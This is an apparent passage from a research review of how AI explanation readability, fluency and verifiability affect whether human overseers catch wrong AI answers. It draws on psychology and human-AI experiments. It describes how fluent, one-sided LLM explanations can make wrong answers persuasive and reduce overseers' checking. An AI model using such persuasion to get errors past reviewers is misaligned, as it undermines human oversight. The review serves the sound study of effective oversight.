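Readers of the simplified texts were also more confident in their answers, by 0.24 points on a scale from −2 to 2, and rated the questions 0.33 points easier on the same scale. Confidence rose significantly even in biology and in literature and philosophy, two subjects that Guidroz and colleagues don't include in their list of comprehension gains. They warn that higher confidence is a poor guide to whether people have understood more.

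The participants took surveys for money, so they had a reason to hurry, which probably lowered scores in every group. Scores on some questions fell after simplification, but the sample was too small to show whether this happened by chance or because the rewriting had distorted the text.

### Understanding a text that is wrong

The question with the largest improvement, 38 points, was about a lung disease. The original text used the phrase "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma", while the simplified version explained that emphysema damages the air sacs in the lungs. Both versions correctly stated that patients' lungs exchange gases poorly.

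Suppose the simplified text had wrongly stated that these lungs exchange gases unusually well. The question asked what happens to the lungs "according to the passage", so a reader who believed the mistake and repeated it would still have shown that they understood the passage. To notice the mistake, a reader would have to compare the sentence with something else, such as another part of the text or what they already know about lungs. Google's team had good reason to exclude people with that knowledge, because they might have answered the questions without using the text, but an overseer relies on such knowledge to catch errors.

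The same is true of the faulty explanation of the tank problem, in which a pump that takes out 15 litres a minute removes 200 litres in 20 minutes. A reader can report the 200 litres correctly but will notice the error only by multiplying 15 by 20, which gives 300.

Comprehension still matters because people can't check a claim they don't understand. The biomedical result suggests that jargon keeps many people from understanding a text and that a good rewrite can help them.

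### How ease could weaken scrutiny

Processing fluency, the feeling that a text is easy to take in, depends on the typeface and the contrast between print and background as well as the wording. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) describe how this feeling could stop people from noticing an error.

Familiar things are easier to take in than new ones, so in their account people treat ease as a sign of familiarity, even when it comes only from clear print. Familiarity then makes a statement seem true, perhaps because a claim people think they have heard before is probably one that others believe. Once a statement seems true, people examine it less closely and trust the first response that comes to mind.

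Song and Schwarz cite earlier experiments that support parts of this chain. People were more likely to accept statements such as "Orsono is a city in Chile" when the colour of the print made them easy to read. They were also more likely to accept "woes unite foes" than a non-rhyming version with the same meaning.

Clear prose could harm an overseer's judgment in two ways. If it makes every answer seem a little truer, acceptance bias rises but d′, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, stays the same. If it also leads the overseer to stop examining the steps, d′ falls too. Rennekamp's finding that investors relied more on easy-to-read disclosures could fit either pattern.

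### Missed contradictions

Fluent text would do less harm if readers could tell when they had failed to understand it. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) tested this in *The illusion of knowing* with 94 psychology students. Each student read three short texts, two of which ended with a pair of contradictory sentences. For example, one text stated that voters' preferences often fluctuated and then explained "this stability" in their opinions.

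Glenberg and colleagues told the students that the texts might contain contradictions, asked them to look for any, and went through a practice text that had two. After each text, the students rated how well they had understood it on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an "illusion of knowing" when a student missed the contradiction but gave a rating of 3 or 4.

Some students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, while others read two introductory paragraphs first. The last sentence either referred back to something the reader supposedly already knew ("this stability") or presented the same idea as a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions").

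| Length of text | Wording of the contradiction | Students who caught it | Students who missed it but felt they understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Refers back | 89% | 6% |
| One paragraph | New conclusion | 68% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | Refers back | 64% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs | New conclusion | 38% | 51% |

In the worst case, half the students missed a contradiction between two neighbouring sentences and believed they had understood the text. Glenberg and colleagues think the wording matters because a phrase like "this stability" makes readers look back for the stability and find none. When a sentence presents a new conclusion instead, readers have nothing to look for, so they add it to what they have read. The last step of an AI explanation is often a new conclusion of this kind, introduced by "so" or "therefore".

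In texts without a contradiction, the students still flagged one of the last two sentences 15% of the time when they read one paragraph and 19% when they read three. Combined with average detection rates of 79% and 51%, these false alarm rates give a d′ (a measure of how well they told faulty texts from sound ones) of roughly 1.8 for the short texts and 0.9 for the long ones. So the extra paragraphs made the students worse at telling the two apart, not just more reluctant to flag sentences.

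The experiment did not compare plain texts with difficult ones, so it does not show that plain wording makes the illusion worse. But Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar technical term. A plain rewrite removes those terms, so it may also remove many of the moments when readers would have stopped to think, while leaving any false claims in place.

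Even careful readers can miss a contradiction. *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* describes an experiment in which people who missed a contradiction often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither, or explained the conflict away. The paper attributes this to readers holding too firmly to their overall interpretation of the text or to what they believed before reading it.

Training in a subject does not necessarily make people better at judging what they have understood. Glenberg and Epstein, in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, asked students of physics and music theory to read 16 texts from the two fields and rate how confident they were that they could judge inferences from each one. The more expertise students had in a field, the less closely their confidence matched their scores on texts from that field. Students with more training may have rated their general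 knowledge of the subject instead of their grasp of each text.

### Easy science and confident readers

In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave people without scientific training easier and harder versions of arguments for scientific claims. Readers found the easier arguments more persuasive, had more confidence in their own assessment of them, and had less desire to ask an expert. Researchers now call this the easiness effect.

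*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a later experiment in which Scharrer's team used real articles. The 73 German participants imagined a friend had asked them about a medical claim, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They then read an article about it from either the popular press or a publication for medical professionals. After reading a popular article, they agreed more with the claim and were less likely to feel they needed an expert. The researchers suggest that a simplified account may give readers the impression of a "fairly complete picture", according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*.

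Processing fluency is one possible explanation. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) describes another, in which people who follow a simple account conclude that the subject itself must be simple. If readers of AI explanations make the same mistake, warning them that the problem is harder than it looks should help. In an earlier experiment by Scharrer's team, such a warning reduced the effect but did not remove it.

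Prior beliefs also matter. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) tested 43 students who strongly believed that people cause climate change, using easy and difficult texts that either supported or contradicted that belief. Easier text affected how the students judged a claim only when the claim agreed with their belief. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a clear explanation may be most likely to mislead an overseer when the AI's wrong answer is the one they expected.

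The 2025 experiment, with 179 participants, extended the research to animated videos. Those who saw plain-language summaries found the studies more credible and were more confident that they could evaluate them than those who saw scientific abstracts. They did not feel significantly more able to make decisions without further information. First showing people a video designed to counter the bias made no difference.

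*Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, in which 1,467 people read four short research summaries that varied in how easy the text was and how scientific it sounded. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Easier text had no effect on how much people trusted the summaries or their authors, but a more scientific style increased trust. An AI explanation full of technical terms might therefore gain as much undeserved trust as a plain one, or more.

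Jonas and colleagues measured trust in the text and its author, so their result does not rule out an effect on readers' confidence in their own judgment. These experiments also did not measure how often people could tell a sound claim from a false one. Greater agreement with an easy text is good if the text is right. Being less willing to ask for help is more worrying in an overseer, because passing doubtful cases to a specialist is one of the main ways to stop errors the overseer can't confirm alone.

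### Would harder text make people think?

If easy text makes people less careful, difficult text might make them more careful. A study published in 2007 by the psychologist Adam Alter and three colleagues seemed to confirm this. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the problems in clear black print got an average of 1.90 right, while those who read them in small, pale grey italics averaged 2.45.

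Song and Schwarz tried a task closer to catching an error in a text. If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Song and Schwarz warned 32 students that some questions might be misleading and told them to answer "can't say" if so. When the Moses question was in a clear font, 88% answered "two" and 6% "can't say". When it was in a grey script font that was hard to read, 53% answered "two" and 40% "can't say".

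The difficult font also did harm. When students were asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, it reduced the share who correctly answered Switzerland from 88% to 53%. Nobody called this question misleading, so these errors were not strictly false alarms, but the font seems to have made students doubt a correct answer. Only 15 to 17 students saw each font. In a second experiment, with 60 students and a different misleading question, the difficult font cut wrong answers to that question from 47% to 23%, but the drop in correct answers about Switzerland was not statistically significant.

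Later experiments did not reproduce Alter's result, which had appeared in several bestselling books. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. The average score was 1.43 with a normal font and 1.42 with a hard-to-read one. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit from the hard-to-read font.

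They also traced the original result to a single problem, about how long it takes machines to make widgets. Only 4 of the 20 students with the clear font had solved it, compared with 16 of the 20 with the hard font. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the students with the clear font had probably just done unusually badly.

Alter and his colleagues replied that a difficult font might help only people who can solve the problems once they think harder. Meyer and colleagues tested this and found no such effect. Yale students did no better with the hard font. Neither did the 2,145 people who solved all three problems after a hint that the tempting answers were wrong. Before the hint, their average scores were 2.46 with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard one. In the four experiments that recorded times, people took slightly longer with the hard font (53 seconds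 instead of 50), but their answers were no better.

Most other tests have not supported the idea either. Meyer and colleagues gave the Moses question to 539 people waiting for a fireworks display in Boston. With a normal font, 69% answered "two", compared with 66% with a hard one, which is not a significant difference. Unlike Song and Schwarz, they did not warn people about misleading questions, so this was not an exact repeat. Alter's team had also reported that a hard font helped people judge logical arguments. A large attempt to repeat that experiment, listed in FORRT's record of replications, *Overcoming intuition*, found an effect close to zero and slightly in the opposite direction. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit for people with either weak or strong number skills.

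There are a few exceptions. *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample* (Korn, Ries and colleagues, 2017) reports that a hard font made people somewhat less sensitive to how the researchers described a choice. Meyer and colleagues also think that hard fonts may help people remember a text, perhaps because they read it more slowly. But these benefits are too small and unreliable to justify giving overseers text that is unpleasant to read, and hard-to-read explanations don't remedy overreliance.

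These failures also weaken the case against easy text. If people reason no better with a difficult font than with a clear one, the evidence doesn't support the claim that ease makes people think less carefully, at least for fonts. Wording could still be different, because it changes what readers understand as well as how easily they read.

### Texts that leave work to the reader

Another way to make readers work harder is to let them make some of the connections between ideas themselves. *Are Good Texts Always Better* (McNamara and colleagues, 1996) tested this with science texts for junior high school students. The more explicit versions linked sentences more clearly, stated the theme and added background information. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the explicit text. Those who knew more sometimes did better with the least explicit version, especially on tasks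 that required inference or problem solving.

The likely reason is that knowledgeable students had to work out the missing links themselves and could do so, while students without the knowledge were left with gaps. In *How less clarity could improve active processing*, Mercado (2022) suggests using fewer words such as "therefore" in educational texts, or asking questions that make students connect two ideas.

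Applying this to AI explanations would be risky. The students were learning from correct texts, so any sensible link they worked out would improve their understanding. An overseer who fills a gap may supply the correct step and never discover that the AI's answer depends on a wrong one. In a problem as short as the water tank, working out the missing step would expose the error, because the result would not match the AI's answer. In a long legal or medical argument, the overseer may have no final figure to compare.

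The experiment shows that no one level of explicitness is best for every reader. A sentence that one reader needs may keep another from making a useful inference. The benefit came from leaving out connections, not from using obscure words or convoluted sentences.

### Does a feeling of clarity end inquiry?

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen gives a more general reason to be wary of clear explanations. People can't investigate everything, so they need a way to decide when to stop. Nguyen argues that they stop when a matter feels clear, a feeling that usually comes with understanding. But a manipulator can make a set of ideas feel clear without helping people understand it, so that they stop investigating before they find its flaws.

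Nguyen's idea of clarity is broader than plain wording and includes the feeling that a set of ideas makes it easy to categorize things, see connections and produce explanations. A conspiracy theory can give its believers the same feeling even if its documents are long and badly written. A manipulator can create that feeling more easily than an honest author, because a theory that doesn't have to be accurate can be as neat as its inventor likes.

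People need shortcuts because, as Nguyen puts it in later work, we are limited beings in a world far too large for any of us to understand alone. Overseers with many answers to check have to stop examining each one at some point.

Experiments best support the claim that people can feel they understand when they don't. The students who missed contradictions still rated their understanding highly, and in Google's trial, confidence rose even in subjects without a clear gain in comprehension. But comprehension also rose in the trial as a whole, so the feeling of understanding is a useful, if unreliable, guide.

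There is less evidence that simple words alone make readers feel they understand. Studies by Scharrer and her colleagues suggest that easy text makes people more confident in their own judgment, but Jonas and colleagues found no effect on trust, and clear fonts do not seem to reduce careful reasoning. These experiments did not test whether a neat but false account might be more convincing than a plain sentence.

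For oversight, the most important claim is that people stop investigating once something feels clear, and the evidence for it is limited. Scharrer's readers reported less desire to consult an expert after reading an easy text, as Nguyen would predict. But they were saying what they would want in an imaginary situation. The researchers did not give them a real chance to investigate further and record when they stopped.

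## When does an easier explanation lead people to check more?

The best argument for readable explanations is that overseers have limited time and check an answer when the check seems worth the effort. An explanation that makes checking easier should therefore lead them to check more often and catch more errors. But if people with limited time stop investigating once something feels clear, easy explanations should lead to fewer checks.

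### What a check costs and what it saves

Suppose an overseer reviews insurance payments that an AI system has calculated. The system gets 10% of them wrong, and every error that gets through costs 60 minutes of work later. A check that always exposes an error therefore saves an average of 6 minutes, and it is worth doing if it takes less time than that. In general, a check pays off when

p × e × L > c

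Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, e is the chance that a check exposes the error, L is the loss from missing it, and c is the cost of checking. The figures in the table are invented and assume that a check exposes every error (e = 1).

| Situation | Time to do the task alone | Time to check with the explanation | Average saving from a check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy claim | 3 min | 2 min | 6 min | Check |
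| Hard claim, slow explanation | 12 min | 10 min | 6 min | Accept unchecked |
| Hard claim, quick explanation | 12 min | 4 min | 6 min | Check |
| Hard claim, slow explanation, missed error costs 200 min | 12 min | 10 min | 20 min | Check |

The explanation helps the overseer catch more errors only in the third row. An easy claim is worth checking by hand, so the explanation only saves a minute. Similarly, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that supporting text made people faster at judging AI answers without making them less accurate. On a hard claim, the slow explanation takes almost as long as redoing the work, so a sensible overseer skips it. In the last row, errors are so harmful that the overseer would check even without an explanation.

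Plain wording helps only if reading takes up much of the checking time. If the overseer spends 7 of the slow explanation's 10 minutes deciphering the prose, a plain rewrite could cut the check to 4 minutes. If the overseer spends 8 of them looking up clauses in the insurance policy, a rewrite can save at most 2 minutes, and the overseer will still skip the check. A rewrite may also leave out the step that contains the mistake. If a 4-minute check exposes only half the errors, it saves an average of 3 minutes, which is less time than it takes, so it is no longer worth doing.

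*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives a similar rule. A rational person accepts the AI's answer if its chance of being right exceeds their own chance minus the ratio of effort to stakes. With 12 minutes of effort and 60 minutes at stake, that ratio is 0.2, so someone who would be right 95% of the time would accept answers from any system that was right more than 75% of the time. Overreliance can therefore be sensible for the overseer even though it is bad for the customer whose payment is wrong.

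Better AI makes checking less worthwhile. If the error rate in the example falls from 10% to 2%, a check saves only 1.2 minutes on average, which is less time than even the quick explanation takes. In a related result, *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if an employer pays people only for accurate work, the cost of keeping them from simply submitting the AI's output grows without limit as the AI improves.

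People may also misjudge the effort involved. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people, who overestimated how much time and effort AI saved them on simple tasks. Other people's behaviour matters too. In a computer simulation, *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) found that making checking easier was not enough to prevent widespread overreliance, because social influence still encouraged use without checking.

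### Five experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people check an AI more when checking takes less effort, in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50.

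The explanation was the AI's route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake. The researchers compared four ways of showing the route against showing only the AI's suggestion.

| Format | What people saw | Overreliance compared with the suggestion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight | The route drawn on the maze | Lower on hard mazes, no clear change on easy or medium ones |
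| Written directions | A list such as "left, up, right" beside the maze | No clear change at any difficulty |
| Incomplete highlight | A drawn route that stopped where it hit a wall | Lower on hard mazes, the only ones tested |
| Salient highlight | A drawn route that turned blue after a wall | Zero on hard mazes, the only ones tested |

The paper reports these effects as estimates from a statistical model, apparently in log-odds. In the first study, with 340 people, the estimate for highlights on hard mazes was 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). The odds of accepting a wrong exit were therefore almost six times as high without the highlight. If people accepted 50% of wrong exits without it, an effect of that size would reduce the rate to about 15%. The estimate was 0.92 on medium mazes, with an interval that included zero, and only 0.16 on easy mazes.

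The second study added 170 people who saw written directions. On both medium and hard mazes, their odds of accepting a wrong exit were about five times those of people who saw highlights. Both formats gave the same route, and the directions already used very simple words. They were hard to use because people had to trace a long list of turns through the maze, so easier vocabulary would not have helped.

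The finding of zero overreliance with the salient highlight comes from an exploratory study in which only 15 people saw that format. Each faced three wrong answers, so the result rests on 45 decisions. A program that can turn the line blue at a wall has also already detected the error, so it could reject the answer itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed this format to test whether any overreliance would remain when the mistake was obvious, and it is more useful for that than as a model for real explanations.

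An exploratory analysis suggests that greater suspicion of every answer was not the main reason highlights reduced overreliance. Highlights raised overall accuracy on hard mazes, where most of the AI's answers were right and general suspicion would probably have lowered accuracy.

In the fourth study, 114 people each worked at two pay rates, 1 cent and 50 cents per hard maze solved correctly. The odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 2.5 times as high at the lower rate. Highlights again reduced overreliance, and by more than in the first study.

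Other experiments on rewards have had mixed results. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also found that paying for accuracy made people more likely to override AI advice. But in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes took longer to decide and still tended to defer more to wrong recommendations.

In the last maze study, 76 people could earn 100 credits by solving mazes with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits if they also had an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlight on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlight than for written directions. They most valued the explanations that saved them the most work, though this measures their preferences rather than how many errors they caught.

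*To Trust or to Think* (2021) suggests instead that people rarely think through each suggestion and form general habits about when to follow the AI. In its experiment with 199 people, designs that forced people to think, such as making them wait for the explanation, reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that such designs make it harder to simply rely on the AI. They also point out that the designs made people accept fewer of the AI's right answers, which suggests that people became more suspicious, not necessarily better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

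The claim that people check more when an explanation makes checking easier is hard to disprove. Whenever an explanation fails to help, supporters can say it did not make checking easy enough. Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues began two experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They saw no large effect and stopped early. Afterwards they concluded that even five paragraphs were so easy to skim that the highlights saved little effort. That is plausible, since many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text. But the clear benefits came from mazes, and overseers of language models mostly read text.

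The simulated AI also gave ideal explanations, which real systems rarely produce. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) quotes Vasconcelos as saying, of the shortage of explanations that take much less work to verify than doing the task, "Maybe we need to build some." The maze studies remain good evidence that people accept fewer wrong answers when checking is much easier, at least in a puzzle with one definite solution. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know how far the results extend to other tasks, such as high-stakes decisions or questions with no single correct answer. As AI systems take on harder tasks, people may gain more from explanations that stay easy to check.

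### Explanations that settle the answer

A route drawn through a maze can prove that an exit is the right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they allow this kind of verification. The paper compares the maze to a class of computer science problems whose solutions can take an enormous amount of computation to find but are quick to check.

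Their evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies, which records whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In 24 cases, the explanation did not let the person verify the AI's answer, usually because it only marked the words or factors that had most influenced the AI. The pair failed to beat both partners in 21 of these cases. They succeeded in the other three, but so did pairs in which the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining five explanations allowed verification, two of them interactively, and the pair beat both partners every time.

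The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, when the results were already public. The tasks also differed in many other ways. The table is better support for the general idea that verification matters than for the claim that nothing else does.

Two explanations in the same format can be equally easy to read, yet only one may let the reader verify the AI's answer. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted source, the reader can accept the answer at once. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check whether the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

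A drawn route helps people check only some answers. A valid route proves that an exit can be reached, but if the route goes through a wall, there may still be a valid one. A route to one exit would also be little help in checking which of three exits is closest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

People who spot an AI's error must also find the right answer themselves. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let people recognize every correct answer. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would improve only to 82%, because they would have to solve the other 90% of problems unaided.

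An explanation that only shows how an AI reached its answer can mislead the person checking it. They may miss an error if the AI's reasoning is plausible but wrong, or reject a correct answer if the AI reached it for a bad reason. Even a faithful explanation can lead to either mistake, and Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision.

Their survey mostly covers systems that classified text, images or records, from before language models routinely wrote long explanations. The problem remains when explanations are written in fluent prose. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

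### When the overseer has nothing to compare

People can verify an answer only if they know enough to recognize a correct one. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied this in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against that answer.

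Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of each biography by how much people disagreed about it without AI help. The score ran from 0, when everyone gave the same answer, to 1, when the answers were no better than random guesses. The biographies that the AI got wrong had scores from 0.1 to 0.66.

On easy biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with the AI's wrong answer less often than people who saw none. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared for the hardest ones. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for choosing the correct profession (p = 0.118), so the finding is tentative. People who saw highlights still chose the AI's wrong answer more often than people with no AI help, including on easy biographies.

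The apparent conflict with the maze studies, where highlights helped only on the hardest mazes, arises because the two teams mean different things by difficulty. A large maze takes more effort than a small one, but anyone who follows the drawn route will reach a definite answer. A biography is hard when several answers seem plausible, even though it takes no more effort to read than an easy one. A highlighted word such as "patients", for example, would fit a physician, a surgeon or a psychologist.

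Zhang and colleagues note that medical diagnosis is often hard in this way. One patient's scan may be no more complicated than another's but leave the diagnosis less clear. They think highlights of this kind suit large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut content moderation cases, where a person could spot a wrong classification but has little time for each case.

The analysis covered only answers that the AI got wrong, so we cannot tell whether highlights helped people separate right answers from wrong ones on the easy biographies or made them more suspicious of every suggestion. The AI was also a simple word-based classifier. A language model could give fuller reasons, but they would help only if they gave the reader something to judge the answer by.

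### A simple formula and a missed mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that simpler explanations don't always expose errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, usually with help from a statistical model. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. It estimated the price as $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000.

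The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet:

(3 × $350,000) + (726 × $1,000) − $260,000 = $1,516,000

More than a million dollars of this comes from the bathrooms, even though the home has only one bedroom. People who could see the formula had enough information to spot the problem.

The first experiment assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups saw predictions from a model that used either two or eight features, with or without its formula. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same rounded predictions for nearly all of the apartments, including the one with three bathrooms.

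People who saw the two-feature formula were best at working out what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people whose eight-feature model was hidden. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw either formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw neither. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

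In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model. Seeing its formula made no difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and half of its 800 participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula did worse again, but with it there was no significant difference.

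Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload kept people who were busy with the formula from noticing how odd the apartment was. Making their own estimates first, or reading the warning, would have drawn their attention back to the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula also made the worst estimates on ordinary apartments, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

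Overload may not be the whole explanation, because the two-feature formula contains only three numbers and still did harm. The formula may also have given people a reason to accept the price. Once they could see where $1,516,000 came from, they may have stopped asking whether it made sense, as Nguyen's account of clarity would predict. The warning would help with either problem, so the fourth experiment does not distinguish between them.

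Another possible explanation is that people became attached to a figure that was too high. In the first two experiments, they guessed the model's prediction before estimating the price, and this may have happened to those who guessed well. The fourth experiment weakens this explanation, because it left out the guessing step and the effect remained.

This was a simple pricing model, and people gave estimates in dollars instead of accepting or flagging an answer. The formula made the arithmetic easy to check, but the arithmetic was correct. The mistake was to value a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment as highly as the first, and people could notice it only if they knew something about apartments. The result still matters for newer systems because a language model can also write a clear explanation in which every step follows from an unreasonable assumption.

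Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about unusual cases, hiding the formula until someone asks for it, or having people make their own estimate first. A warning works only if the system can recognize the unusual case. Having people estimate first avoids this problem, but on a hard task it takes much of the time the explanation was meant to save.

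## Do explanations written by language models expose wrong answers or make them convincing?

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* used this ability to prepare an experiment with 12 factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. When asked why one answer was correct, and then why the other was, ChatGPT produced a paragraph of supporting detail each time.

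An overseer usually sees only one of those paragraphs. If the answer is wrong, the explanation may contain an error that reveals this, or it may give the overseer reasons to believe the answer. Several experiments have tested which happens more often by comparing people who see an explanation with people who see only the answer or some other kind of support. The results are evidence about explanations in general more than about readable ones, because the experiments did not change only the wording while keeping the content fixed.

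### Links and contradictions

The 308 participants, all adults in the US, each answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta always gave an answer, sometimes with an explanation, links to three web pages, or both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

| What Theta gave | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
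|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The d′ values are calculated from the published acceptance rates. Two are negative because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot test got right, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

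Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and reduced their acceptance of wrong ones by 10 percentage points, which is what an overseer needs. But people who got both explanations and sources accepted 77% of the wrong answers, almost as many as people who saw only the answer.

Participants could also write a follow-up question for Theta. They did so 65% of the time when a wrong answer came without support, and 28% of the time when it came with an explanation. This is better evidence than Scharrer's experiments for Nguyen's claim that people stop investigating once something feels clear, because participants had a real chance to ask, although Theta never replied.

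Most people, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When people opened one, they took about twice as long and answered 60.1% of questions correctly, compared with 49.2% when they had links but opened none. Careful people may be more likely to click, so reading the pages may not account for the whole difference in accuracy. The researchers had also checked that the links were real and relevant, but an overseer can't assume that links will be.

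Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions were not planted, so the gap could partly come from differences between the questions. Even so, most people accepted an answer that the text disproved, just as Glenberg's students often missed a contradiction between neighbouring sentences.

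### Five kinds of support for hard science problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how explanations affect people who cannot check the answer themselves. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the Indian Institutes of Technology entrance exam. Their 125 participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problems.

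Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes a reasoning trace. People earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

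| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The last two columns are again calculations from the published rates, with a higher c meaning a stronger leaning towards accepting answers.

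Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation improves their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. All four kinds of text gave a higher d′, the measure of that ability, than the answer alone, and the reasoning trace gave the highest. They also write that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group with no explanation, but the summary group did too, and so did the trace group, though only barely.

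The same problem affects their main measure, "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups.

A one-sided explanation or a trace roughly doubled c, meaning that people became more willing to accept answers in general, but the two-sided explanation hardly changed it. People who saw the two-sided explanation caught 53% of the wrong answers, compared with 46% for those who saw the answer alone and 42% for those who saw the one-sided explanation. Where missed errors do serious harm, that difference would matter more than the slightly higher d′ of the trace.

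But these differences may be due to chance. With 25 people in each group, the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven answers. The 95% margin of error for the difference between any two d′ values is roughly ±0.5, which is larger than the largest gap in the table. The study therefore cannot show which text works best, or whether any of them works better than the answer alone.

### The explanations people like

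After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes 83.0% of the time for the one-sided explanation, 72.4% for the two-sided one, 64.0% for the summary and 56.5% for the trace. The one-sided explanation was the least faithful by design, because a different model had written it afterwards to justify the answer. It also had the lowest detection rate of the five conditions.

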